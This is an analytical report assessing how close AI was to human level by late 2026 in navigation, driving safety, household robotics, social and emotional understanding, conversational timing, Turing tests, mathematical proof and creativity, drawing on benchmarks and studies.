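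Room-to-Room, a benchmark from 2018, tests how well a model follows directions, such as going past the sofa and stopping at the stairs, in scans of real buildings. People stopped within three metres of the right place 86% of the time. By 2023 the best model did so 80% of the time in buildings absent from its training. But in this test the model jumps between fixed viewpoints and can't bump into anything. In a version that requires continuous movement, the success rate was only around 55% at that point. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, so these scores don't show how close machines were to people by late 2026.

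### Driving

Driverless taxis provide by far the most evidence on machines that get around in public. Waymo, the largest US operator, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company publishes its crash rates per million miles beside a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes involving | Waymo | People | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
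|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals are calculated from Waymo's crash counts and treat the human rate as exact. The last row is based on only three crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the benchmark rate. The count of three could rise, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has the police report.

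The method comes from peer-reviewed work by Waymo's own researchers. The most recent such study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary of the study, its cars had injury crashes at intersections 96% less often than human drivers, and injury crashes involving pedestrians 92% less often.

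*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an outside study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, also examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies that run driverless cars have to report even trivial bumps, whereas people often don't report crashes. The researchers therefore read the description of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for people. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40, which means 60% to 75% fewer crashes per mile.

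The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than people's, but that figure is based on two crashes. Waymo cars very rarely ran into the back of another vehicle. Other drivers ran into them about 40% less often than into human-driven cars, though that difference could be due to chance. There were three crashes with cyclists, too few to support any conclusion.

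The size of the benefit depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's figure includes an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars mostly drive. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they raise the human rate considerably. A harsher test would compare all the injury crashes Waymo counts for its own cars, 0.67 per million miles, with only the police-reported injury crashes of human drivers, 1.49 per million miles in the figures from Teoh and colleagues. Waymo's rate would still be about 55% lower, although the years and cities don't match exactly. It is hard to find a plausible benchmark that would reverse the result.

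The comparison has other limits:

- It leaves out motorways, where Waymo has driven few miles, and none of the cities gets much snow.
- Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so fewer people were there to be hurt.
- The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.
- There are too few miles to judge deaths. People in the study by Teoh and colleagues were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so Waymo's total mileage would lead us to expect only about six.

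The results apply only to Waymo, because other companies don't publish enough mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types. This method doesn't need mileage data, but it can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

A low crash rate also doesn't fully measure navigation, because a taxi could take a wrong turn or block a street without hitting anything. When a Waymo car encounters something confusing, it can request information from a person elsewhere. People can drive in a city they have never visited, but analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars travel only on roads that have been mapped in advance.

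### Household tasks

Homes vary more than roads, and a home robot has to handle objects as well as reach them. The OECD rated robots at level 2 of 5 for robotic intelligence, noting that they could get around places with a ready-made map but had difficulty with unforeseen changes. It put robot vacuum cleaners at level 1 and home assistants for people with disabilities at level 5.

BEHAVIOR, a benchmark from Stanford University, tests whole chores in a realistic simulator. Its first challenge, in late 2025, used 50 chores, such as picking up rubbish and putting away Halloween decorations. Many took several minutes and involved more than one room. Teams knew the chores in advance and had 200 human demonstrations of each. Robots earned partial credit for each condition they met, such as having one of three pumpkins in the cupboard. The winning system scored 26%, so it completed at most about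 a quarter of its attempts. Robot models improved a good deal in 2026, so this result may now understate what they can do.

Trials in real homes have been more encouraging, though the tasks were simpler. In 2025 Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in homes absent from its training data by having a robot put dishes in a sink or clothes in a basket. The company varied the number of homes in the training data and found that with about 100, the model did nearly as well as one trained in the test home itself. This is good evidence that training on many different homes can replace training in the home where the robot will work. The robot still made mistakes, and tidying a bedroom is easier than cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

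OK-Robot, built by researchers at New York University and Meta in 2024, picked up a named object and dropped it at a named place in 58.5% of attempts across ten unfamiliar homes. In tidier rooms it succeeded in 82%. However, someone first had to scan each room with a phone, and McKinsey wanted robots to work without such preparation.

### The coffee test

The coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's home, needs all the abilities in this section at once, along with hand skill. Robots have shown some of the steps separately:

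| Step | What robots have shown |
|---|---|
| Open the doors | Yes, with practice. A Carnegie Mellon University robot reached 95% on unfamiliar doors, drawers and fridges, after up to an hour of practice on each. |
| Find the kitchen | Yes. This is close to the search task in six unmapped homes. |
| Find the coffee, a cup and the machine | Partly. Robots can find things in plain view, but searching a stranger's cupboards is harder. |
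| Work out how the machine operates | Partly. A vision-language model can often explain a machine from a photograph, but a robot has to turn the explanation into movements. |
| Make the coffee | Yes, on a familiar machine. A Physical Intelligence robot made espresso for more than half a day in 2025. |
| Carry it to another room | Yes for wheeled robots in restaurants, but not reliably through a cluttered home. |

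No laboratory appears to have published a pass on the whole test under the original conditions. A robot that can do each step separately may still fail the whole test. If the six steps were independent, a robot that managed each one 90% of the time would serve coffee in only 53% of homes. They aren't independent, since a robot that puts the cup down slightly off-centre makes the next step harder. The espresso robot also never had to deal with a machine that someone else had left half full of old grounds. A robot could make up for mistakes by noticing them and trying again, as people do, so recovery may matter more than a higher success rate on any single step.

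### Was McKinsey right about navigation?

In 2020 McKinsey wrote that robust navigation "with no human priming" would take years of work, and that academic demonstrations hadn't come close to it. The forecast was right for robots that have to do useful work in unfamiliar places. More than six years later, they can often find an object in an unfamiliar home but can't be relied on to complete a chore there.

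The remark about demonstrations was too pessimistic if it was meant to include mapping. Vacuum cleaners from iRobot, Brooks's old company, had been making their own maps of people's homes since 2015, and the DARPA robots explored unmapped caves the year after the primer came out. In driving, Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and now has a better safety record than people, which makes it robust by any ordinary standard. But it achieved this with prepared maps and remote helpers, so it has not met the requirement of no human priming.

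McKinsey also thought that a simple domestic robot might be available within a decade, perhaps with a remote human pilot at first. That forecast has held up well. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, and planned to have its staff control it remotely for chores it hadn't learned.

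## Can AI read people and respond to them as people do?

Language models choose better responses to written emotional situations than the average person does. They are much worse at live conversation, where they have to notice small cues, judge when to speak and adapt to the other person. People often find an AI's words of comfort more compassionate than a human's, but value them less when they believe an AI wrote them.

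### The parts of social engagement

The table divides social engagement into five parts because a single score would hide these differences. It also shows the closest headings in the lists from the OECD and from Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

| Part | OECD dimension | DeepMind ability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading social cues | Social perception | Social perception | Noticing that two colleagues are arguing |
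| Working out what others think | Social perception and social problem solving | Theory of mind | Realising that a friend doesn't know the café has closed |
| Choosing a fitting response | Affective skills and social problem solving | Social skills | Comforting someone who has lost a job |
| Timing | Social communication | No separate entry | Waiting while someone searches for a word |
| Keeping up a relationship | Social memory and identity | Mostly under memory | Asking how last week's operation went |

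The OECD's seventh dimension, embodiment, affects all five, since a robot, unlike a chatbot, can nod or step back. DeepMind's distinction between social perception and theory of mind is useful for testing because a system might detect that a caller's voice is shaking without inferring that she thinks she is about to lose her job.

### Reading social cues

*Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 AI models with people's judgements of 250 three-second videos. At least ten people had rated each video on questions such as to what extent the people in it were facing each other, acting together or communicating. The researchers recorded the numbers each model produced internally for each video, rather than asking it these questions. They used 200 of the videos to fit a formula that predicted the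 average human rating from those numbers, and tested the formula on the other 50.

Many vision models predicted ratings of scene features, such as the size of the space, about as well as the agreement between raters allowed, but they did poorly on social features. Language models given people's one-sentence descriptions of the videos did better on average at predicting whether people were acting together, but the people who wrote the descriptions had already watched the videos and identified what was happening. The models were mostly image networks rather than the vision-language models of 2026, and the simple formula used to predict the ratings may miss information that a model stores in a complicated way.

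A follow-up, *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025), suggests that most vision models fail to capture how bodies are arranged in three dimensions, including where people are looking. People can use such information even when they see little else. In *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (2026), volunteers predicted people's interactions with a robot. Four volunteers who saw only moving stick figures averaged 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and beat every model trained on the same figures. Five who saw the video averaged 0.77, higher than vision-language models. The groups were very small, but the task is close to what a robot in a lobby has to do.

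Robots also need to notice their own social mistakes. *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER, a Google model for robots, scored only 0.296 at detecting whether a robot had made an error or shown competence. On a related task, giving the model an image as well as text lowered its score from 0.382 to 0.342. These preliminary results give no sign that a model is good at this just because it was built for robots.

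General-purpose models look better in Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), *PsycheMME*, a test of 17 models with 1,000 questions about videos of social situations. The score for each answer is

s = a × c × e × l / 1.44,

where a is whether the answer is right, c whether the model gave an informative explanation, and e and l, which go up to 1.2, how well the evidence supports the explanation and how logical it is. A right answer with an ordinary, acceptable explanation gets 1/1.44, or 69%. On questions about who was speaking, looking or gesturing, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92%.

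However, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, got 64% of the answers right from the questions alone, without the video, and 77% with all the inputs. Much of the raw score therefore comes from social common sense or from spotting unlikely options. The main results also include no human scores, so they don't show how far any model is from the human level.

### Do faces show what people feel?

McKinsey's example of social engagement was reading emotion from a face or tone of voice. Automatic emotion recognition has reached human accuracy, according to the introduction to *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025). Accuracy here usually means matching the label that observers chose after looking at a face, without anyone asking the person pictured what they felt. Observers often disagree. In AffectNet, a large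 collection of face photographs, two people labelling the same photograph chose the same emotion only about 60% of the time.

In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence that faces reveal emotions. They concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not reliably. Barrett estimates that angry people scowl less than 30% of the time. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have heard a bad joke.

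Suppose that 10% of the people in an office are angry, that 30% of the angry people scowl, and that 10% of the others do. The chance that someone who scowls is angry is then

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 25%.

A system that detected scowls perfectly and reported every scowl as anger would be wrong three times out of four, and would miss 70% of angry people.

Faces are still informative. In 2021 Alan Cowen and colleagues used a neural network to analyse six million videos from 144 countries, and found that 16 kinds of expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world. For instance, people in many countries looked awed at fireworks. But the network learned its labels from human observers, and the typical expression at fireworks doesn't show what a particular person there feels.

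Barrett's objection implies that an emotion-recognition score measures how well an AI agrees with human observers, not how well it detects feelings. An AI that agrees with observers as well as they agree with each other has reached the human level at interpreting faces, but it also repeats their mistakes. That may be enough for a robot that has to understand why everyone in a room thinks someone is angry. It isn't enough for call-centre or hiring software that is claimed to detect how a person feels. To test that claim, researchers would need people's own reports of their feelings and some knowledge of the situation, and even self-reports can be wrong.

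### Theory of mind

In a study described in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-olds do. A research assistant had written forty new tasks so that the model couldn't have memorised them. Other models were easy to confuse. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", can't see inside, and believes the label. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the story to make the bag transparent, the older GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that the person would know it held popcorn.

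Harder tests nest one belief inside another, as in "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that many such questions are easier than they look. If Amy and Ben watch each other watching the cake go into the cupboard, a model can answer by reporting where the cake is. If Ben then leaves and Amy moves the cake to the fridge, Amy knows that it is in the fridge but thinks that Ben thinks it is in the cupboard. To answer now, the model has to distinguish the move that both of them saw from the one that only Amy saw.

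You and colleagues count the events that a question depends on. For a chain of k people,

r = |{s₁, …, s_k}|,

where s₁ is the latest event that settles what the first person believes, s₂ the latest that settles what the first person thinks the second believes, and so on. In the first story r is 1 and in the second it is 2. A question really tests k levels only if r = k. At the highest level of three earlier benchmarks, this was true of just 36%, 7% and 2.5% of the questions.

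The researchers then wrote 1,000 questions that all met the condition. These are the percentages that models answered correctly when asked directly:

| Levels of belief | GPT-6 Sol | Average of four leading models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0 | 73.5 |
| 2 | 62.0 | 44.6 |
| 3 | 58.5 | 43.6 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 36.0 | 21.9 |

People in a small pilot got 33% right overall and only about 9% at the two highest levels. They couldn't reread the stories while answering, so the comparison favours the models, but there is no reason to think most people would find the hardest questions easy. The models' low scores on those questions are evidence against claims that AI has very deep theory of mind, but hardly evidence that it is below the human level. Their fall to 62% at the second level is more concerning, because children usually pass simple second-order tests between the ages of six and nine,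 although these stories are more complicated.

You and colleagues also had the models turn each story into a record of who saw what, and who knew that they saw it. An ordinary program then used the record to look up the answers. On the written narratives, GPT-6 Sol scored 78% with this method, up from 58% when it reasoned step by step in words. The model could evidently extract most of the relevant facts but lost track of them when it had to combine them. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, so they would presumably give credit for such a program if developers built it in.

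Understanding people also involves knowing why they did something and what they would have done in different circumstances. *SocialReasonBench* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 532 questions about scenes from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game whose story branches with the player's choices. The game's script gives a definite answer to questions such as "What would have happened if she had lied?", which real life doesn't. Eight models did fairly well at recognising intentions and predicting behaviour, but had difficulty with causes and alternative outcomes. Some errors may reflect the game writers' conventions more than a poor understanding of people.

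### Choosing a fitting response

Schlegel and colleagues gave five tests of emotional intelligence to six language models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, in December 2024 and January 2025. Each model took each test ten times. In a typical question, a colleague tells you in tears that he has been dismissed, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. The five possible responses include staying to listen at the risk of being late and offering to talk another day. The human scores used for comparison come from the studies that validated the tests.

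| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best action in a distressing situation | 78% | 52% |
| Working out which emotion a situation causes | 78% | 60% |
| Identifying two emotions from a longer description | 85% | 67% |
| Managing one's own emotions at work | 86% | 56% |
| Managing another person's emotions at work | 75% | 45% |

The models scored 81% on average and the people 56%. Some of the questions are online, so the models may have seen them in training. But the gap was largest, at 30 points, on the two workplace tests, and the questions about managing one's own emotions are under copyright, so they are probably harder to find.

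Another problem with those two tests is that they measure both habits and knowledge in people, but mainly knowledge in language models. They ask what the test-taker *would* think or do, and someone who knows that brooding is unhelpful may honestly answer that they would brood. A model has no experience of its own to report and can pick the answer that psychologists recommend. The human groups were also mostly students, with some university staff and online workers, and were not chosen to represent adults in general.

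Schlegel and colleagues then had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of the tests, which 467 people took along with the originals. Average scores were almost the same, 63% on the new versions and 62% on the old. Scores on individual tests differed more, with one new version much easier than the original (93% against 69%) and another much harder (47% against 68%). The results are still good evidence that the model had general knowledge about emotional situations and wasn't only recalling answers.

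An earlier study by Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024), *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, had a similar result. Three of five chatbots did better than a group of 276 people at choosing suitable behaviour in social situations. Both studies use short written descriptions in which someone has already picked out the relevant facts. In real life, people have to notice those facts themselves, and might miss, for example, that a colleague is upset.

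### Are AI replies more empathetic?

Schlegel and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which health professionals compared doctors' and ChatGPT's replies to medical questions from an online forum, without knowing which was which. The professionals judged 45% of ChatGPT's replies to be empathetic or very empathetic, compared with under 5% of the doctors'. ChatGPT's replies were about four times as long, and the doctors were volunteers with little reason to write at length, so the result is better evidence of effort than of what doctors can do.

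In 2025, Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues at the University of Toronto reported four experiments in which 556 people read descriptions of personal experiences and replies written by AI or by humans. Participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate, even when the human replies came from trained crisis-line workers and even when participants knew which replies came from an AI.

Matan Rubin and colleagues seemed to find the opposite in the same year. In nine studies, 6,282 people described an emotional situation of their own and received a reply written by an AI. The researchers told some participants that a person had written it. Those participants found the reply more empathetic and supportive and felt better after reading it, but the benefit shrank if they suspected that the person had used AI. When people wanted emotional engagement, they consistently chose a human over an AI.

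The two results are compatible because Ovsyannikova's team compared AI-written replies with human-written ones, while Rubin's team compared different labels on AI-written replies. Readers can prefer an AI's words to a typical person's and still rate those words higher when they believe a person sent them. If the words affect ratings more than the label does, an AI reply labelled as such will still score higher than a human one, as in Toronto. In 2024 Yidan Yin and colleagues at the University of Southern California varied both words and label in one experiment and found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard, but an AI label made them feel less heard.

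Rubin's participants also needed comfort themselves, whereas the Toronto readers were judging replies to somebody else. Someone who has just lost a parent may care much more about who is replying than a third party does.

AI can therefore give the fitting response that McKinsey's item requires, at least in short written exchanges, but it doesn't fully meet the item's requirement that people want to engage with it. Better wording can't remove the penalty for being an AI, though it might shrink as people get used to AI. The penalty was concentrated in replies that expressed shared feeling or care, so it may matter little to someone who mainly wants to be understood or to get advice.

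### Timing in conversation

People usually start to reply about 200 milliseconds after the other person stops speaking. That gap is too short to hear the end of a sentence and then think of an answer, so listeners must predict when a turn will end. But a quick reply isn't always right, because a speaker who trails off may still be thinking. A listener who says "mm-hm" in the middle of a sentence is usually encouraging the speaker to continue.

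Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, built a test around this. It has 9,728 moments, mostly from recorded conversations, and human annotators labelled what the speaker wanted at each one, such as an immediate answer, time to think, or a brief sign of attention. They considered silence acceptable in 90% of cases where the speaker was holding the floor, but only 5% where the speaker wanted an answer. For each kind of moment, the difference between a system's timing and people's is

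d = ∫ w(t) (P(t) − H(t))² dt,

where P(t) is the share of cases in which the system has begun to respond by time t, H(t) is the same share for people, and w(t) gives more weight to the times that matter most. If a system has nearly always jumped in after one second, when people would nearly always still be waiting, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the system loses a lot of marks.

People scored 0.86 on an overall measure that also covers the length of replies and talking over others. The best of 11 voice systems, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, scored 0.47. The systems tended to answer everything quickly and rarely made the small overlapping responses that people use to show they are listening. The scores matched people's opinions of the conversations quite well, with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.46 for an older method that counts any fast reply as a success.

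In *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026) studied a different failure, in which models don't interrupt when a speaker needs them to. They wrote 40 monologues of about 50 seconds and varied one sentence in each, so that the speaker said something neutral, asked a direct question, made a false claim or mentioned doing something dangerous. One model, PersonaPlex, started to speak in 7% of trials after a false claim, 10% after a neutral sentence, 16% after a mention of a dangerous action, 34% after a direct question and 83% after a 1.5-second silence. Telling the models in advance to interrupt made little difference.

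People are also reluctant to correct each other in mid-sentence, and Peng and colleagues didn't test human listeners, so the models' silence alone doesn't prove that they failed. Their replies are stronger evidence of failure. Given ten seconds of silence in which to reply, PersonaPlex and a related model, Moshi, challenged the false claim in about 15% of their replies and warned of the danger in 4% to 7%. Mostly they continued the conversation about the topic. These are research models, and a stronger language model would probably detect the danger if it received a transcript, but a voice assistant for an elderly person has to detect it while the person is still talking.

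Timing was also the weakest ability of all 17 models tested in *PsycheMME*. When Hu and colleagues asked whether and when to respond to someone in a video, the best model chose correctly 67% of the time. Almost half of the models' correct answers on timing had explanations that the video supported poorly or contradicted, compared with 8% of other correct answers. A vote among eight leading models lowered accuracy to 58%, because several of them often made the same mistake.

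### Keeping up a relationship

No test yet compares an AI with a human friend or colleague over months. Hu and colleagues asked how earlier exchanges and a person's preferences should affect a response, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91%. But they supplied the relevant history with each question, whereas a friend has to remember it without help and realise that it matters.

Shamsaie and Modarressi gave their voice systems a profile of each speaker, based on about 15 minutes of speech, that described habits such as how long the person tends to pause. In many cases the conversation alone didn't make the speaker's intention clear, but the profile often did. Yet the systems behaved almost exactly the same when the researchers swapped in a stranger's profile, which shows that they weren't using the information to adapt.

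Other studies measure how a long relationship with an AI affects the person. In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI had nearly 1,000 people use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for four weeks. By the end, those who used it most were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less. This doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused the loneliness, since lonely people may talk to it more.

People can want such a relationship, but their attachment is poor evidence that an AI system understands them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. The company quickly restored the model for paying customers. The OECD had earlier described GPT-4o as having no sense of identity.

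### Does an AGI have to feel?

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is understanding what someone feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling it with them. Schlegel and colleagues tested only cognitive empathy. They argue that many uses of AI need nothing more, because a chatbot can listen, give good advice and help people feel understood whether or not it feels anything. Burnell and colleagues' approach leads to the same conclusion, since they judge what a system achieves and not how it does so.

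The psychologist Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, argues that empathy matters to us partly because the other person gives something up to offer it. A friend who stays up to comfort you loses sleep, while an AI that can comfort a million people at once gives up nothing. Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and philosopher, argues with two colleagues that a doctor's feelings direct attention to what matters to the patient, so a doctor who felt nothing would miss things. Michael Inzlicht, who co-wrote the Toronto study, has argued that AI has advantages over human empathisers because it doesn't get tired or favour people like itself.

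Halpern's argument is not a reason to add a separate entry for feelings to a capability list. A good enough test of an AI's consultations will show whether, without feelings, it misses what matters to patients. If it misses nothing, the argument fails. Perry explains convincingly why people value human comfort, and the explanation fits Rubin's results, but it concerns what the comfort means to the person who receives it and doesn't identify anything the AI is unable to do.

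The human comparison also counts against making feeling a requirement. Some people with psychopathic traits understand others' emotions well but share them very little, and we don't doubt that they have general intelligence. A waiter who smiles through a bad day shows social skill, although the smile doesn't match the feeling. Brooks asked for "true empathy", which is reasonable to want from a companion. But if an AGI list included it, someone would have to find out whether a machine feels anything, and none of the tests described here can do that.

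### Why users' impressions are weak evidence

The OECD warns that people see social responsiveness where there is none. The classic example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. It picked out keywords and turned the user's statements into questions without understanding them. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him develop it, but she still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

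Researchers could check for this effect by sometimes sending people a warm reply that the AI had written to somebody else's story. If people rated these replies nearly as highly as replies to their own stories, the AI's success would come more from its general tone than from understanding. In the Toronto experiments, readers saw the story beside each reply, so they had some chance to notice a poor fit, but they were still rating how compassionate the replies seemed to them.

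### Is AI still at level 2?

The OECD's rating of 2 out of 5 for social interaction was fair to GPT-4o, judging by later tests of the model. In *SocialOmni*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed models a short clip of a conversation and asked who was speaking, whether a particular person should speak next, and what that person should say. GPT-4o identified the speaker and the words correctly 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was right about whether to speak in 50.5% of cases, while always answering "yes" would have scored 64%. When it correctly chose to speak, its replies were the best of any model tested. GPT-4o received a transcript and still frames instead of live sound and video, which probably lowered its scores.

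GPT-4o's theory of mind was also fragile. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the model did only slightly better than chance on stories that researchers designed to confuse models about people's beliefs.

For level 3, the OECD expects an AI to interpret body language, infer what people intend, keep a consistent personality, learn from past encounters and manage simple turn-taking. The models of late 2026 plausibly infer intentions well enough, at least from text and edited video. They are weaker at adapting to individuals and at turn-taking, where the best voice system scored little more than half as much as people. The OECD's account of its method requires a system to meet every part of a level, and by that standard level 2 still looks right. If meeting most of the parts is enough, it is easy to argue that a chatbot reaches level 3, but harder to argue it for a robot that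 can't tell when it has made a social mistake.

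## Has AI met the demands for language, problem solving and creativity?

Language models can pass for people in short conversations, and in autumn 2026 AI proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. There is far less evidence that AI can work out why a household lamp won't turn on. Models beat the average person on some tests of creativity, but they often repeat themselves and each other.

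### Language

In 2020 McKinsey wrote that AI had "no understanding of context over multiple sentences", which even toddlers handle easily. A program with that weakness would soon be recognized as a machine in conversation, so models' success in the Turing test is some evidence that they have overcome it.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used Turing's original arrangement, in which an interrogator talks to a person and a machine at the same time. The interrogator exchanged text messages with both on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 online workers, and the analysis covers 1,023 games. These are the shares of games in which the interrogator took the AI for the person:

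| System | Instructions | Taken for the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play an introverted young person who uses slang | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1 | The same | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 | Convince the interrogator that you are human | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | The same | 36% |
| ELIZA, the 1960s program | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Convince the interrogator that you are human | 21% |

Interrogators who couldn't tell the AI from the person would choose the AI as the human half the time. The actual interrogators chose GPT-4.5 much more often than that when it played a character, so they found it more convincing than the real person. ELIZA's low score is evidence that they weren't just guessing.

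The test measures how human a system seems more than how well it understands. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it is far better at language, and playing a character doubled GPT-4.5's score without improving its grasp of language. Interrogators mostly made small talk and judged by writing style and the flow of the conversation. They probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and some took a mistake as a sign of a real person. A typical game had eight messages, so a pass is no evidence that a model can follow a long manual or notice what its author left unsaid. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for reading comprehension, which is better evidence on that.

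*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for a model. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. That gives a score of (17 − 16) / 36 = 0.03, where 0 means guessing and 1 means always right. The model met the pass criterion the researchers had set in advance. But with so few games, the true score could be as high as about 0.35, so Finnish judges may still have a modest ability to spot the machine.

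### Problem solving

In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the behaviour of fluids. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 372 results at once on 6 October. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) explains that the conjecture states, roughly, that a problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even when a poor approximation is enough.

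On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The 167-year-old hypothesis concerns how closely a simple formula can predict the number of primes up to a given size. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

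Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checkers. The Unique Games proof also has a Lean version. Some of the other October results don't, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of them, quotes OpenAI's warning that these could have problems. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts and corrected 14 because of sign errors, according to the Chinese news report *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (Huxiu, 2026).

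Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reports that some people wondered after the Riemann proof whether advanced superintelligence was beginning. McKinsey gives a much simpler example of problem solving, in which a home robot replaces a blown light bulb or calls someone.

The OECD's problem-solving scale helps explain how AI could do the first and not the second. At level 2, someone has already stated the problem in technical terms. At level 3 the description is in everyday language, and at level 4 the AI has to identify the problem itself. A famous conjecture is already fully stated, and the AI can use a proof-checker to test its answer. In this respect even the Riemann hypothesis is a level 2 problem, though an extraordinarily hard one. The robot has to identify the problem with the lamp without being told, as at level 4.

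Diagnosing the lamp also means choosing what to check. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the bulb has blown and a 10% chance that the whole room has lost power. Changing the bulb takes three minutes, while a glance at another lamp takes five seconds. If only one thing is wrong, the quickest method on average is to check causes in order of

p / t,

where p is the probability of the cause and t the time needed to check it. The figures here are 0.004 per second for the bulb and 0.02 for the power, so the robot should look at the other lamp first.

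A language model can easily reason this way when someone describes the room, but the robot has to notice that the lamp should be on, recognize that the other lamp is evidence, and handle a hot glass bulb. In 2024 the OECD listed physical common sense as a remaining gap, and there still seems to be no established test of household diagnosis. The light bulb alone wouldn't be a good test, because a smart bulb that drops off the home network can prompt an alert on its owner's phone, which nearly meets McKinsey's 2020 wording without any common sense.

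### What counts as creative?

Psychologists usually define a creative idea as Frey and Osborne did, as one that is both new and valuable. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden added that it should be surprising, and distinguished three ways of producing such ideas:

- **Combining** familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists compared the atom to a solar system.
- **Exploring** what an established style or set of rules allows, as when a composer writes a new fugue.
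- **Transforming** the rules themselves, so that people can have ideas they couldn't have had before. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found new kinds of geometry.

Boden also separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to the world. A child who invents a joke that thousands of others have told is creative in the first sense. This is the fairer standard for comparing AI with ordinary people, since few of them ever have an idea that is new to the world. But it is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody can easily check whether a joke it produces was in its training data.

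Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind left creativity out of their ten faculties because judgements of quality are subjective and differ from field to field, especially when a work has entirely new features. Another reason is that novelty and quality may be general features of intelligent behaviour. The researchers would instead test abilities that contribute to creativity, including knowledge of the world, problem solving and, under executive functions, producing a wide variety of ideas.

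Their second reason is more convincing. Anyone who solves an unfamiliar problem has produced something new and useful, so a separate creativity score might count the same ability twice. The first reason applies well to novels but poorly to mathematics, where a proof-checker can confirm that a proof is valid. The risk of testing only the components is that an AI could do well on all of them and still write dull stories.

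The OECD created a scale for creativity but found no comprehensive benchmark to go with it. It notes that researchers have defined human creativity in a hundred or more ways, so even tests of people are controversial. Existing AI tests each cover one field and mostly measure how effective and varied the results are. That is enough for the lower levels of the scale, but the higher levels also require an AI to have its own intentions, judge its own work and adapt to changes in its field, none of which these tests measure.

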